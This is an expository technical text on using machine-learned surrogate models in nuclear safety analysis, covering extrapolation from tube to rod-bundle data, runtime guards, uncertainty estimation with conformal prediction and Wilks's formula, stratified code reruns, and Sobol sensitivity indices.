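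The new networks were trained on 24,320 measurements in tubes. Their basic version has four inputs: pressure, mass flux, quality and heated equivalent diameter. For a tube, the heated equivalent diameter is the tube's diameter. For a channel between rods, it is four times the flow area divided by the heated perimeter. As an illustration, rods 9.5 mm in diameter spaced 12.6 mm apart, center to center, give a value of 11.8 mm. The network receives the same value for an 11.8 mm tube, although the channel between rods is open at the sides.

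*Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles* (Furlong, Salko and colleagues, 2026) first simulates eight experiments on 25-rod bundles. The best network was a hybrid that corrects the 2006 look-up table. Its mean absolute error was 6.4 percent, compared with 21.3 percent for the table alone. Its mean signed error was 1.30 percent, because positive and negative errors partly cancelled. The hybrid overpredicted the critical heat flux, which is the dangerous direction, in six of the eight experiments. The simulations also used a channel-mixing coefficient that an earlier study had tuned to this test rig.

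*Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* describes a much larger test on 4,935 experiments from a database of the Electric Power Research Institute. The bundles had 9, 16 or 25 rods in a square grid. CTF failed to converge in 72 cases, mostly at low flow, which left 4,863. The study included six networks, three with the four basic inputs and three that also received the heated length. For every case it compared the conditions that CTF calculated at the critical location with the tube data:

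| Overlap between bundle cases and tube data | Four inputs | Heated length added |
|---|---|---|
| Bundle cases within every minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 67.0% |
| Bundle cases inside the convex hull | 48.7% | 35.6% |
| Median distance from a bundle case to the nearest tube case | 0.692 | 0.845 |
| Median distance from a tube case to the nearest other tube case | 0.024 | 0.033 |

The distances are in standardized units. A typical bundle case was almost 30 times as far from the tube data as tube cases were from each other. A box would have accepted 67 percent of the bundle cases, including many that the hull excludes. The heated equivalent diameter exceeded the tube maximum in 33.0 percent of the cases, which accounts for nearly every case outside the box. The hull percentages may be a little low because the study built the hull from only some of the tube measurements.

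The errors rose accordingly:

| Model | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | Bundle cases with error over 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 look-up table | 11.9% | 23.5% | 45.7% |
| Pure network, four inputs | 7.6% | 20.2% | 38.7% |
| Pure network, heated length added | 5.4% | 18.3% | 32.0% |
| Hybrid with table, four inputs | 6.9% | 15.5% | 29.1% |
| Hybrid with table, heated length added | 5.1% | 21.8% | 43.2% |

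All four networks were still more accurate than the look-up table, whose error also doubled, so engineers could reasonably prefer them to the existing method. But anyone relying on the tube results would have underestimated the error by more than half and wrongly chosen the hybrid with heated length, which was the most accurate network in tubes but only slightly better than the table in bundles. A range check on heated length would not have triggered a warning, because every bundle's heated length was within the range of the tubes.

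Some of the added error comes from CTF. In one example, changing the mixing coefficient altered the calculated margin to critical heat flux by more than 45 percent. The study does not report separate errors for cases inside and outside the hull, so it is unclear how many bad predictions a stricter check would have caught. Overall, the methods underpredicted the critical heat flux, which is the safer direction for an error.

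No check on the four inputs could detect the change from a closed tube to an open channel, because none of the inputs describes it. They can also omit how the heat changes over time. In a draft report on critical heat flux models, the NRC notes that developers generally fit these models to steady experiments, in which the power rises slowly, while safety analysts apply them to accidents. Engineers have historically considered this conservative and have often run a few transient tests to confirm it. A surrogate's documentation therefore needs to list fixed conditions, such as the geometry, fuel type and version of the original code, as well as numerical limits.

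### Why the check must run at every step

When a surrogate replaces the whole code and maps an accident's inputs directly to the figure of merit, it is enough to check once, before the calculation, that the inputs are within range. When a surrogate runs inside a time-stepping code, its output changes the calculated state of the plant, which supplies the surrogate's inputs at the next step. An error can therefore push the inputs away from the training data, where the next error is likely to be larger.

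Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, measured this drift in a simulation of a collapsing star. They used a neural surrogate to replace the code's calculation of how neutrinos interact with matter, which runs in every cell at every step. The coupled simulation reached states 73 times as far from the training data as real states were from each other. Entropy rose to 62, although it had never exceeded 7.8 in a real run. One network that explained 98 percent of the variance in a test on saved states crashed the simulation within two steps.

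A climate model in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes in a Comprehensive Atmospheric Model* (2024) drifted in a similar way. It produced liquid clouds at heights where the air is too cold for liquid water, and the network kept making predictions from these impossible states. Tests on saved data had barely revealed the problem.

The drift is sometimes harder to notice. *Validation-Gated Multi-Agent Governance for Online Adaptation of Thermal-Hydraulic Surrogate Models* (2026) warns that after a change in operating conditions, a surrogate for a nuclear test facility can produce smooth curves that are physically wrong. An analyst looking at a temperature plot would have no reason to suspect an error.

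### How a runtime guard works

A runtime guard is conventional software that decides at each step whether the code may use the surrogate. It provides the means of preventing use outside the limits that ONR expects, and it resembles the system boundaries that the three regulators recommended. For a surrogate that replaces one module, it could work as follows:

1. Before the run, the guard compares the geometry, the fuel type and the code version with the list of fixed conditions. If any of them differs, the run does not start.
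2. At each step, it collects the values that the other modules are about to send to the surrogate and rejects any that are missing or physically impossible.
3. It checks these values against the minimum and maximum for each input, then against the stricter boundary.
4. If the inputs pass, the surrogate runs. The guard then checks the output, for example for a negative mass or an error in the energy balance.
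5. If the inputs or the output fail, the guard calls the original module with the same inputs and discards any output from the surrogate.
6. If the original module is unavailable or does not converge, the guard stops the run and flags the result as invalid.

Whenever the guard rejects a step, it also records the time, the inputs and the limit they violated. From this log, the developer can see where to add training runs, and a reviewer can see how much of the accident the surrogate calculated. In a training simulator there is usually no time to call the original code, so the guard can only stop the exercise or warn the instructor that the display is no longer reliable.

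Step 5 works only if the original module can take over from the surrogate in the middle of an accident. A core degradation module, for example, requires the amount of cladding already oxidized in each cell. If the surrogate has returned only the flows and temperatures that neighboring modules use, this information no longer exists. The developer therefore has to decide before training that the surrogate will update the module's whole state.

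### Clipping and handover

Clipping out-of-range inputs instead of calling the original module can cause large errors. In clipping, the guard moves the input to the nearest limit and runs the surrogate anyway. Suppose the permitted range ends at a cladding temperature of 1,500 K and the code reaches 1,700 K (illustrative figures). By the Baker-Just equation, an oxide layer of a given thickness grows about six times as fast at 1,700 K as at 1,500 K. The clipped surrogate would therefore calculate only about a sixth of the heat from the reaction, and the predicted temperature would be too low. The rest of the code would also receive an ordinary-looking answer, with no sign that the input was out of range.

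Clipping does not reliably prevent a crash either. Thümmler and Kuroda tried limiting the electron fraction, the entropy and the density one at a time. Each time the simulation still failed after about 550 steps, because the whole state had drifted, not just one variable. Clipping is defensible when an input is outside the range by only a rounding error, if the guard records it.

If the code calls the original module whenever the inputs leave the permitted range, the output jumps at the boundary, because the surrogate and the original module give slightly different answers there. The solver may then take shorter time steps. If the plant's state stays close to the boundary, the code can switch back and forth between the two at every step. A simple remedy is to return to the surrogate only when the inputs are well inside the permitted range again.

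Another remedy is to blend the two answers:

output = λ × surrogate + (1 − λ) × original module

where λ falls gradually from 1 to 0 as confidence in the surrogate declines. Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Training Data*, did this in a climate model with a network that also predicts its own error. When its confidence was low, they mixed in the conventional calculation of rising and sinking air. With noise added to the training inputs, their simulations stayed stable for at least 20 years, but so did versions that used only the network, so the blending was not the reason for the stability. Blending also saves no time where λ is between 0 and 1, since the code has to run both models.

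### Lost speed

Every rejected step costs time. Let p be the replaced module's share of the original computing time, and let d be the fraction of calls that the guard sends back to it. Let r be the cost of a surrogate call and g the cost of a check, both relative to a call to the original module. Thümmler and Kuroda give the overall speed-up as

S = 1 / [1 − p + p(g + d + (1 − d)r)]

For example, take p = 0.6, r = 0.01 and g = 0.02 (illustrative figures). The code runs 2.4 times faster if the guard rejects nothing, 1.9 times faster if it rejects 20 percent of the calls, and 1.4 times faster if it rejects half. The benefit disappears at

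d = (1 − g − r) / (1 − r)

which is 98 percent here. In the star simulation, an expensive check lowered this break-even point to 53 percent, while the guard typically rejected about 97 percent of the calls. The guarded simulation was 4 to 6 percent slower than the original code. A better surrogate hardly helped. One network survived four times as long as another without a guard, but the guard still rejected 98.1 percent of its calls, compared with 99.7 percent for the other.

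This was an extreme case, and the replaced calculation took less than a fifth of the computing time anyway. The result also depends on whether the surrogate's predictions feed back into its later inputs. *Using Bayesian deep learning approaches for uncertainty-aware building energy surrogate models* (2020) describes a surrogate that predicts a building's energy use in a single calculation. Sending the most uncertain 10 or 20 percent of designs to the original simulator lowered the average error of most outputs by 4 to 18 percent. One design's prediction does not affect the next, so the rejected fraction stays where the developer sets it. For a surrogate that steps through time, the developer should measure d in a short coupled run before building an elaborate guard.

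### What the guard misses

A guard can reject nearly every input and still let through enough error to spoil the result. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, Thümmler and Kuroda's guard scored 0.996 at detecting large errors but only 0.66 at detecting the small ones that accumulate. In one run, the original solver handled 99.88 percent of the calls. The simulation never crashed, but after 6,000 steps its central density was 19.9 percent too low.

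Thümmler and Kuroda attribute this to a small systematic bias in the network. Its positive and negative errors did not cancel completely, so the remainder built up from step to step. Inserting one step of the original solver after every 50 steps of an unguarded run did not help either, because the drift had already spread through the whole state. A reactor code may behave better, since the star simulation amplifies errors strongly. Establishing that would require comparing complete guarded runs with runs of the original code.

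### Strict limits and severe accidents

The argument for strict limits is that the training data do not constrain the surrogate outside them. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025), a review of learned formulas for simulating ionized gases, concludes that these formulas cannot be expected to remain accurate outside the range of their training data. A safety case needs a known error, and outside the tested region the surrogate's error is unknown, even if its predictions happen to be right.

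One objection to a guard with strict limits is that it may reject the surrogate just when the fuel starts to overheat, because temperatures and pressures leave their usual ranges during accidents. The analyst would then gain speed in the uneventful hours but not in the part of the accident that determines the figure of merit.

This is a good argument against training only on familiar conditions, but it does not justify extrapolation. A surrogate learns from simulations, so the developer can run the original code at higher temperatures, with larger breaks or longer delays, and extend the training domain to include those conditions. These runs will probably still be needed even if the surrogate is redesigned. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (Lin, 2024) found that, for climate models in a warmer climate, better choices of inputs improved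 the results but did not remove the need to train on several simulated climates.

Extra code runs extend only the range over which the surrogate's error relative to the code is known. Estimating the code's own error requires experiments, which may cover a much smaller range. Suppose experiments support the code's model of core degradation up to 2,200 K, and the developer trains and tests the surrogate up to 2,800 K. At 2,600 K the surrogate may reproduce the code's result to within a few degrees, but the code's own error at that temperature is unknown.

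A guard that checks only the surrogate's training domain would accept this input. Calling the original module would not help, because the surrogate was trained on that module's output. The guard must therefore also check that the input is within the range for which the code has been validated. Outside that range, the run can continue for training or research, but the guard should mark the result so that nobody uses it in a safety case without separate evidence that the code is valid there.

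## Estimating the surrogate's error and adding it to the safety margin

A surrogate still makes errors on inputs that pass the runtime guard, so the analyst has to estimate how large those errors could be and add an allowance for them before comparing the surrogate's result with a safety limit. Wu and colleagues found that most nuclear studies that used machine-learned surrogates to calculate a code's uncertainty left out the surrogate's own error, especially when the surrogate was a neural network. Studies that used Gaussian processes were the main exception. *High-fidelity multi-physics guidelines for model validation and uncertainty quantification* (2026) recommends surrogates for computationally demanding reactor simulations but says that analysts must then estimate an additional model uncertainty.

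### Where the error comes from

Wu and colleagues list five sources of uncertainty in a machine-learning model. The training data may be noisy or have gaps. The model may have to extrapolate, or its structure may be too simple or too complex for the data. Training also involves chance, so repeating it can give a different model. These sources overlap so much that a developer can usually measure only their combined effect.

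Noise is normally the smallest of the five sources of error in a surrogate, because a code returns the same output for the same input. Severe accident codes are a partial exception, since tiny changes in input can scatter their results. The guard handles most extrapolation, so the error estimate mainly has to cover the gaps between training runs, the structure of the model and the randomness of training.

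### Estimates that come from the model itself

If a Gaussian process's covariance function and assumed noise suit the code, about 95 percent of the code's outputs should lie within m ± 1.96s, where m is the prediction and s its standard deviation. *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (2026) describes some mismatch as nearly certain in practical chemistry models. The developer can check for a mismatch by dividing each test run's error by the s predicted for that run. These ratios should have a standard deviation of about 1. A standard deviation of 2 means the errors are typically twice as large as the surrogate predicts.

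Monte Carlo dropout works with neural networks. Ordinary dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, which discourages the network from fitting the training runs too closely. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off during prediction. The developer sends the same input through the network perhaps 100 times and takes the spread of the answers as the error estimate. But this spread depends on the dropout rate p, which the developer chooses. If the weights feeding the output stay the same, dropout there produces a variance proportional to p/(1 − p). Raising p from 0.11 to 0.25, two values that Wu and colleagues used in different tests, would then make the standard deviation 1.6 times as large, even though the developer has no new information about the code.

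A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained on the same runs from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean μⱼ and a variance σⱼ², and the ensemble's variance is

σ² = average of the σⱼ² + variance of the μⱼ

If three networks predict 1,092, 1,100 and 1,108 °C, each with a standard deviation of 10 °C (illustrative figures), the combined standard deviation is about 12 °C. However, the networks are trained on the same runs, so if none of those runs lies beyond a cliff edge, all three can give similar predictions that are wrong by 100 °C.

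In a Bayesian neural network, each weight has a probability distribution instead of a single value. Training starts with an assumed distribution, called the prior, and updates it using the training runs. Computing the exact update takes too long, so developers approximate it, usually with the best match from a family of simple distributions. They then make each prediction many times with randomly drawn weights and estimate the error from the spread of the results. This estimate depends on the prior and the approximation as well as on the runs, and common approximations tend to make the spread too small.

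### How the methods performed in tests

Wu and colleagues compared these methods, along with two versions of conformal prediction, on an artificial problem with a known answer. Their data followed the curve x + 0.02x² + 5 sin x between x = 0 and x = 10, plus random noise. The noise's standard deviation rose steadily from 0.1 at x = 0 to 1.0 at x = 5, then fell back to 0.1 at x = 10. They generated ten random curves of 100 points each, for a total of 1,000 data points. A method that adapts to local error should produce an interval ten times as wide at x = 5 as at either end.

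| Method | Basis of the error estimate | Did it adapt to the local error? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Covariance function and one noise level for all x | No |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Spread when units switch off at random | Hardly |
| Bayesian neural network | Spread over randomly drawn weights | Slightly |
| Deep ensemble | Predicted variances and disagreement between networks | Yes, closely |
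| Split conformal prediction | Errors in separate calibration runs | No |
| Scaled conformal prediction | The same errors, divided by a predicted local error | Yes, with a good model of the local error |

The deep ensemble and one version of scaled conformal prediction came closest to the true intervals. That version used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict both the curve and the local size of the error. When neural networks made both predictions, the intervals adapted well only above about x = 7, because the network predicting the error size did so poorly.

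This ranking may not hold for surrogates. The uncertainty in the test came from noise, and 100 evenly spaced values of x left no real gaps in the data. The training data for a surrogate of a safety analysis code usually has little noise and wide gaps. Wu and colleagues also put the Gaussian process at a disadvantage by assuming the same noise everywhere.

They then used data from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. Copper wires had been irradiated along the height of the assemblies to measure how the neutron flux varies from bottom to top. The models predicted the detector count from the wire using the height and the control rod position. The counts had a statistical error of about 7 percent, and the recorded rod positions were unevenly spread over only about 100 mm of a 600 mm range.

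All three neural network methods closely followed the measured profile in two fuel assemblies, one near the center of the core and one at its edge. The deep ensemble gave the narrowest 95 percent intervals, dropout gave the widest, and the Bayesian network fell in between. Wu and colleagues warn that the ensemble may underestimate the error where the flux varies strongly, while dropout may overestimate it elsewhere. They also compared dropout with a Gaussian process on two control assemblies, using an operating cycle left out of the training. The two methods agreed in one assembly and differed somewhat in the other, which may reflect an imperfect model or chance in the training.

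The SAFARI-1 comparison shows that three reasonable methods can give three different margins for the same prediction, so a developer who reports only one of them has in effect chosen the margin by choosing the method. The comparison concerns the widths of the intervals, and a narrow interval is better only if it contains the measured value as often as it should. The result therefore does not establish that the ensemble was the best choice.

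### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction avoids this choice by using errors that the developer has actually observed. It works with any surrogate. Wu and colleagues knew of no earlier application in nuclear engineering, but the procedure is short:

1. Train the surrogate on one set of code runs and then leave it unchanged.
2. Draw n new inputs at random from the distribution that the safety analysis will use, and run both the code and the surrogate on each. These are the calibration runs.
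3. Calculate the absolute error |code − surrogate| for each run and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For 95 percent coverage, take the k-th smallest error as the half-width of the interval, where k is 0.95(n + 1), rounded up.

With 99 calibration runs, k is 0.95 × 100 = 95, so the half-width is the 95th smallest absolute error. For example, if that error were 30 °C and the surrogate predicted 1,100 °C, the interval would run from 1,070 to 1,130 °C.

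To see why this works, suppose the analyst also runs the code for one new input and sorts its error with the other 99. If the new run is no different in kind from the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It has a 95/100 probability of taking one of the first 95, in which case it is no larger than the chosen half-width. This holds for any error distribution and any surrogate, though a poor surrogate gets a wide interval. At least 19 calibration runs are needed for 95 percent coverage, because with 18 the formula gives the 19th smallest error, which does not exist.

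The derivation depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the errors does not depend on their order. Independent random draws from one distribution satisfy this condition. Extrapolation breaks it, because an input outside the region of the calibration runs can produce an error larger than any calibration error, and the new error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among them. A half-width calibrated on tubes therefore has no guaranteed coverage for rod bundles. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise states that conformal intervals do not control behavior outside the calibration data.

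Exchangeability can also fail inside the permitted range if the developer picks the calibration runs adaptively, drops the runs that crashed, or uses the calibration errors to improve the surrogate. For a surrogate that steps through time, the developer has to simulate whole accidents with the coupled code and count one error per accident, preferably the error in the peak temperature, because states from the same accident do not count as separate calibration runs. Intervals for individual time steps are a poor substitute. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) describes conformal intervals for surrogates run over 100 steps, and notes that the guarantee holds for each component of the output separately but not for the whole field at once.

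### What 95 percent coverage leaves open

The 95 percent coverage is an average over all inputs. In the artificial test of Wu and colleagues, a perfect model of the curve would need a constant half-width of about 1.3 to cover 95 percent of the data. That is more than six times the 0.2 needed at the ends, but it covers only about 81 percent of the data in the middle, where the deviations are largest. If the middle were the region near the safety limit, the analyst would have too little margin there.

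Scaled conformal prediction reduces the problem. The developer divides each calibration error by a predicted local error σ(x), sorts the ratios instead of the errors, and multiplies the chosen ratio by σ(x) at the new input to get the half-width. With a ratio of 2.2, the half-width is about 18 °C where σ(x) is 8 °C and 55 °C where it is 25 °C (illustrative figures). If σ(x) is badly wrong, the average coverage is still 95 percent, but the local coverage is unreliable. A developer who needs a guarantee near the limit can calculate a separate half-width for that region from a separate set of calibration runs drawn there.

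The 95 percent is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the coverage obtained with a particular set follows a beta distribution. For a target of 90 percent and 100 calibration runs, about 46 percent of sets give coverage below the target, and about 10 percent give coverage below 86 percent. By the same formula, a developer with 99 runs and a target of 95 percent has a 1 in 20 chance of getting coverage below 91 percent.

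Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues propose a stricter rule that sets a minimum coverage and the confidence of reaching it. With 99 calibration runs, 95 percent confidence of at least 95 percent coverage requires the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th, which widens the interval. This rule suits a safety case better because the developer will use only one surrogate with one calibration set, and that set may give too little coverage even if the average over many sets is adequate.

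### Wilks's formula

The same kind of counting explains why Wilks's formula requires 59 runs of a code without a surrogate. A random run has a 0.95 probability of falling below the 95th percentile of the code's output. The probability that all N independent runs fall below it is 0.95^N, which is 0.0485 for N = 59. The highest of 59 runs therefore has a 95.15 percent probability of being at or above the 95th percentile. With 58 runs, that probability is just under 95 percent.

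According to *Non-Parametric Order Statistics*, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse built this result into its ASTRUM method, which analysts have used to study large pipe breaks at many operating plants.

The bound is usually pessimistic. On average, the highest of 59 runs lies at the 98.3rd percentile, and Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, found that it tends to overpredict the 95th percentile substantially. The bound also varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, object that repeating the procedure may well give a higher bound. A second set of 59 runs has an even chance of doing so. In a Korean study of peak cladding temperature, Lee found the scatter of the bound as large as the uncertainty it was supposed to measure, and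 recommended using a result ranked below the second highest. The third highest of 124 runs, for example, gives the same 95 percent confidence.

Even when the bound holds, up to 5 percent of the code's possible results can lie above it. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* warns that these rare results may exceed the safety limit.

### Adding the surrogate's error to the result

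Now suppose that the analyst runs a surrogate 59 times instead of the code. Wilks's formula still works, but it bounds the 95th percentile of the surrogate's output. To say anything about the code, the analyst has to add an allowance for surrogate error:

upper bound = highest surrogate output + allowance

As an illustration, suppose the surrogate's highest output is 1,150 °C and the allowance for its error is 30 °C. The bound is then 1,180 °C, which is 24 °C below the US limit of 1,204 °C, so the plant passes. With an allowance of 60 °C, the bound is 1,210 °C and the plant fails by 6 °C. The result changes at an allowance of 54 °C, although the plant, the code and the surrogate's predictions stay the same. An analyst who left out the allowance would report a margin of 54 °C without showing that the result depends on the surrogate's error.

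The allowance does not cover code error, which BEPU usually treats by sampling uncertain parameters of the code's physical models. If the developer held those parameters fixed in the training runs, the analyst has to add their effect separately.

How much effort to spend on estimating the allowance for surrogate error depends on the other uncertainties and on how close the output is to the limit. *Rapid evidence assessment of the use of emulators in flood risk analysis* (2025), a review for England's Environment Agency, describes a chain of coastal models in which the surrogate for wave movement contributed only a small part of the total uncertainty, so improving it would have achieved little. But the review also describes a study of a New Orleans levee that failed in Hurricane Katrina. The probability of failure was most sensitive to surrogate errors along the boundary between failing and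 holding, and the researchers used an optimization algorithm to place training runs there. Likewise, an error of 30 °C hardly matters when the highest output is 800 °C, but at 1,180 °C it can determine whether the output exceeds the limit.

### The trap of 59 intervals

Suppose that the 30 °C allowance is the half-width of a 95 percent interval calculated from 99 calibration runs. The 95 percent applies to one randomly chosen prediction, so it does not give 95 percent confidence that the code would stay below 1,180 °C at all 59 inputs. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 59 intervals contain the code's output is 0.95^59, or about 5 percent. The code might therefore give 1,210 °C at an input where the surrogate gave 1,140 °C, and the calculation would not reveal the difference.

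The exact figure is slightly higher because all 59 intervals share one half-width and tend to succeed or fail together. From a formula by Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, the probability is

(95 × 96 × 97 × 98 × 99) / (154 × 155 × 156 × 157 × 158) ≈ 0.093

or about 9 percent.

The analyst also cannot apply the 95 percent to the highest output alone, because the analyst picked that prediction for being high, not at random. Surrogates also tend to smooth out peaks, which makes underprediction more likely among the worst accidents.

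Some of the missed intervals are harmless, because an error in the safe direction does not endanger the plant and an error of 50 °C in a case at 700 °C does not change the maximum. The probability that the 1,180 °C bound fails is therefore lower than 91 percent, perhaps much lower, but the calibration does not show by how much.

A simple correction is the union bound, which divides the permitted failure probability among the predictions. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) describes it for conformal methods. For a total of 5 percent, each of the 59 intervals may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/59, or about 1 in 1,180. With n calibration runs, the lowest failure probability that the conformal method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so the analyst needs at least 1,179 runs. With exactly that many, the half-width is the largest calibration error. The formula of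 Gazin and colleagues lowers the required number of runs only slightly, to 1,121. If the half-width is again the largest calibration error, all 59 intervals succeed when the largest of all n + 59 errors belongs to a calibration run, and the probability of this, n/(n + 59), must be at least 95 percent.

Either number is about 20 times the 59 code runs the surrogate was supposed to save. Even then, the combined confidence is only about 90 percent, because Wilks's bound has a nearly 5 percent chance of failing and the intervals have another 5 percent.

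### A cheaper way to combine the two errors

Covering all 59 predictions is more than the safety case requires. The analyst needs a bound on the code's 95th percentile, and there is a more direct route to it. If the code's output exceeds t + h, then either the surrogate's output exceeds t or the code exceeds the surrogate by more than h. Therefore

P(code > t + h) ≤ P(surrogate > t) + P(code − surrogate > h)

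The probability that the code's result exceeds t + h must be at most 5 percent. Let t be the surrogate's 99th percentile, which the analyst can find almost exactly from a million surrogate runs. The surrogate exceeds t in 1 percent of cases, which leaves 4 percent for cases where the code exceeds the surrogate by more than h. Let h be the largest amount by which the code exceeded the surrogate in any of the random calibration runs. By Wilks's formula, 74 such runs are enough, because 0.96^74 is just under 0.05. The bound t + h then holds with 95 percent confidence.

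This reduces the number of code runs from 1,179 to 74, which is still more than 59. No other split of the 5 percent brings the number below 59, because the error can never be allotted the whole 5 percent. The 74 calibration runs are also random runs of the code, so their highest output bounds the 95th percentile without any surrogate.

The surrogate's advantage is a steadier bound. If h is 5 °C, t + h lies within 5 °C of the surrogate's 99th percentile in every repetition, whereas the highest of 59 code runs may vary by tens of degrees between repetitions. The surrogate loses this advantage if h is 60 °C.

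### Rerunning the original code

Instead of adding an allowance for the surrogate's error, the analyst can rerun the original code for the cases with the highest surrogate outputs and for a random sample of the apparently mild ones. After 59 surrogate runs, for instance, the analyst could rerun the ten highest cases, which would then need no allowance. A small sample of the other 49 will often miss a rare error, though, and rerunning all 59 would make the surrogate unnecessary.

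Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss (2008), in *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation*, turned this combination into a method. The analyst generates a large number of inputs and sorts them into groups, or strata, by the surrogate's output. One of their examples for the 95th percentile uses four strata: the lower half of the outputs, the range from the 50th to the 90th percentile, the range from the 90th to the 95th, and the top 5 percent. The analyst runs the code on an equal number of random inputs from each stratum. To estimate the probability that the code stays below a temperature y, the analyst weights the results by the size of the strata:

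F(y) = 0.50P₁ + 0.40P₂ + 0.05P₃ + 0.05P₄

where P₁ to P₄ are the shares of code runs below y in each stratum. The 95th percentile is the temperature at which F(y) reaches 0.95. Half of the code runs go to the top tenth of the surrogate's outputs, where they are most informative, but the mild cases still get their share. A bad surrogate makes F(y) less precise without biasing it, because the code supplies every temperature.

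Cannamela and colleagues tried the method on a large pipe break simulated with the French code Cathare. The model had 53 uncertain inputs and took 20 minutes per run. They used 1,000 extra code runs as a reference.

| Method | Code runs | 95th percentile of peak cladding temperature | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 1,000 | 928 °C | 6 °C |
| Code alone | 200 | 926 °C | 12 °C |
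| Linear surrogate alone | 30 | 932 °C | about 0 |
| Gaussian process alone | 100 | 912 °C | about 0 |
| Gaussian process alone | 200 | 917 °C | about 0 |
| Linear surrogate with code reruns, two trials | 230 each | 928 and 929 °C | 7 and 10 °C |
| Gaussian process with code reruns | 300 | 917 °C | 9 °C |

Used alone, the better Gaussian process explained 70 percent of the variance in the 1,000 reference runs but underestimated the percentile by 11 °C, an error in the dangerous direction. The estimate's standard deviation was almost zero because Cannamela and colleagues evaluated the Gaussian process a million times. That standard deviation measures only the scatter from random sampling, so an analyst who mistook it for the total uncertainty would have been very confident in a wrong answer.

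The linear surrogate explained only 9 percent of the variance, yet the reruns based on it gave the best results. Reaching the same precision with random code runs alone would have taken roughly 360 to 730 runs instead of 230. Cannamela and colleagues attribute the difference in results between surrogates to how well each one picks out the runs above the 95th percentile. On that measure, the linear surrogate had a correlation of 0.54 with the code, compared with 0.37 for the Gaussian process fitted to 100 runs. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin, because the reruns with the Gaussian process were a single trial and their 11 °C shortfall is about the size that chance alone could produce.

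Stratified sampling can still miss a severe region that the surrogate hides. Suppose 2 percent of all inputs give severe results in the code but fall in the lower half of the surrogate's outputs. They make up 4 percent of that stratum, and 50 random runs there have a 13 percent chance of missing them all.

### When a surrogate repays its cost

For a single bound on one figure of merit, a surrogate rarely saves code runs. Using Wilks's formula directly takes 59 runs, while a surrogate needs training runs, calibration runs and usually some reruns. The Environment Agency notes that training a surrogate for a model that steps through time can likewise take more runs than a conventional method would need to solve the whole problem.

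The balance changes when the same surrogate serves many analyses. Suppose that training takes 500 code runs, calibration 200, and each new analysis 20 reruns, whereas a direct analysis takes 59 runs every time (illustrative figures). For K analyses the surrogate costs 700 + 20K runs and the direct method 59K. They break even at

K = 700 / (59 − 20) ≈ 18

so the surrogate pays off from the 18th analysis. If the analyses concern different plant designs, the calibration runs have to cover all of them, and the conformal guarantee then holds on average over the designs. A design with unusual features needs calibration runs of its own. A new version of the code may also require a new surrogate, and the count starts again from zero.

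A surrogate can immediately make up for the computing time spent building it when a task needs thousands of runs, such as calibration against experiments. For a training simulator, the comparison with stored code runs does not apply. Both uses still need an estimate of the surrogate's error, but there is no need to ask whether 59 code runs would have taken less computing time.

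## Running sensitivity analysis on a surrogate and reading its limits

Sensitivity analysis traces the spread in the figure of merit back to the uncertain inputs, which helps engineers decide which measurements and models deserve more work. It requires enough runs to make building a surrogate worthwhile even for a single study. The calculation may take only minutes on a surrogate, but the result applies to the original code only to the extent that the surrogate agrees with it.

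### First-order and total Sobol indices

A Sobol index is the share of an output's variance attributable to one input or a group of inputs. For an output Y, such as peak cladding temperature, and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when the analyst holds Xᵢ at one value and lets all the other inputs vary. If this average hardly moves as Xᵢ changes, the index is close to zero. The total index is

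Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y)

where X₋ᵢ stands for every input except Xᵢ. The analyst fixes all the others, calculates the variance that Xᵢ can still cause, and averages over the possible settings of the others. The total index therefore includes effects that Xᵢ has only in combination with other inputs.

An input's first-order and total indices can differ greatly. Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2020), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, use a test function with 20 inputs in which the first input has no effect on its own, but its interaction with the second accounts for about 30 percent of the variance. The first input therefore has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of about 0.3. An analyst deciding which inputs to drop should use the total index.

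A simpler function, also invented for illustration, has a cliff edge:

y = x₁, plus 5 when x₂ exceeds 0.98

Both inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The variance of x₁ is 1/12, or 0.083. The jump occurs with probability 0.02, so its variance is 5² × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.49. The total variance is 0.573, which makes the first-order indices 0.083/0.573 ≈ 0.15 for x₁ and 0.49/0.573 ≈ 0.85 for x₂. The inputs do not interact, so the total indices equal the first-order indices.

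### Why the number of runs invites a surrogate

Analysts can't calculate these variances by hand for a safety analysis code, so they estimate them by sampling. A common design starts with two independent random sets of N input vectors, A and B. For each input Xᵢ, the analyst makes a mixed set by copying A and replacing its Xᵢ values with those from B. A mixed run and the matching run from B share only the value of Xᵢ, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the numerator of Sᵢ. A mixed run and the matching run from A differ only in Xᵢ, so half the average squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of Sₜᵢ.

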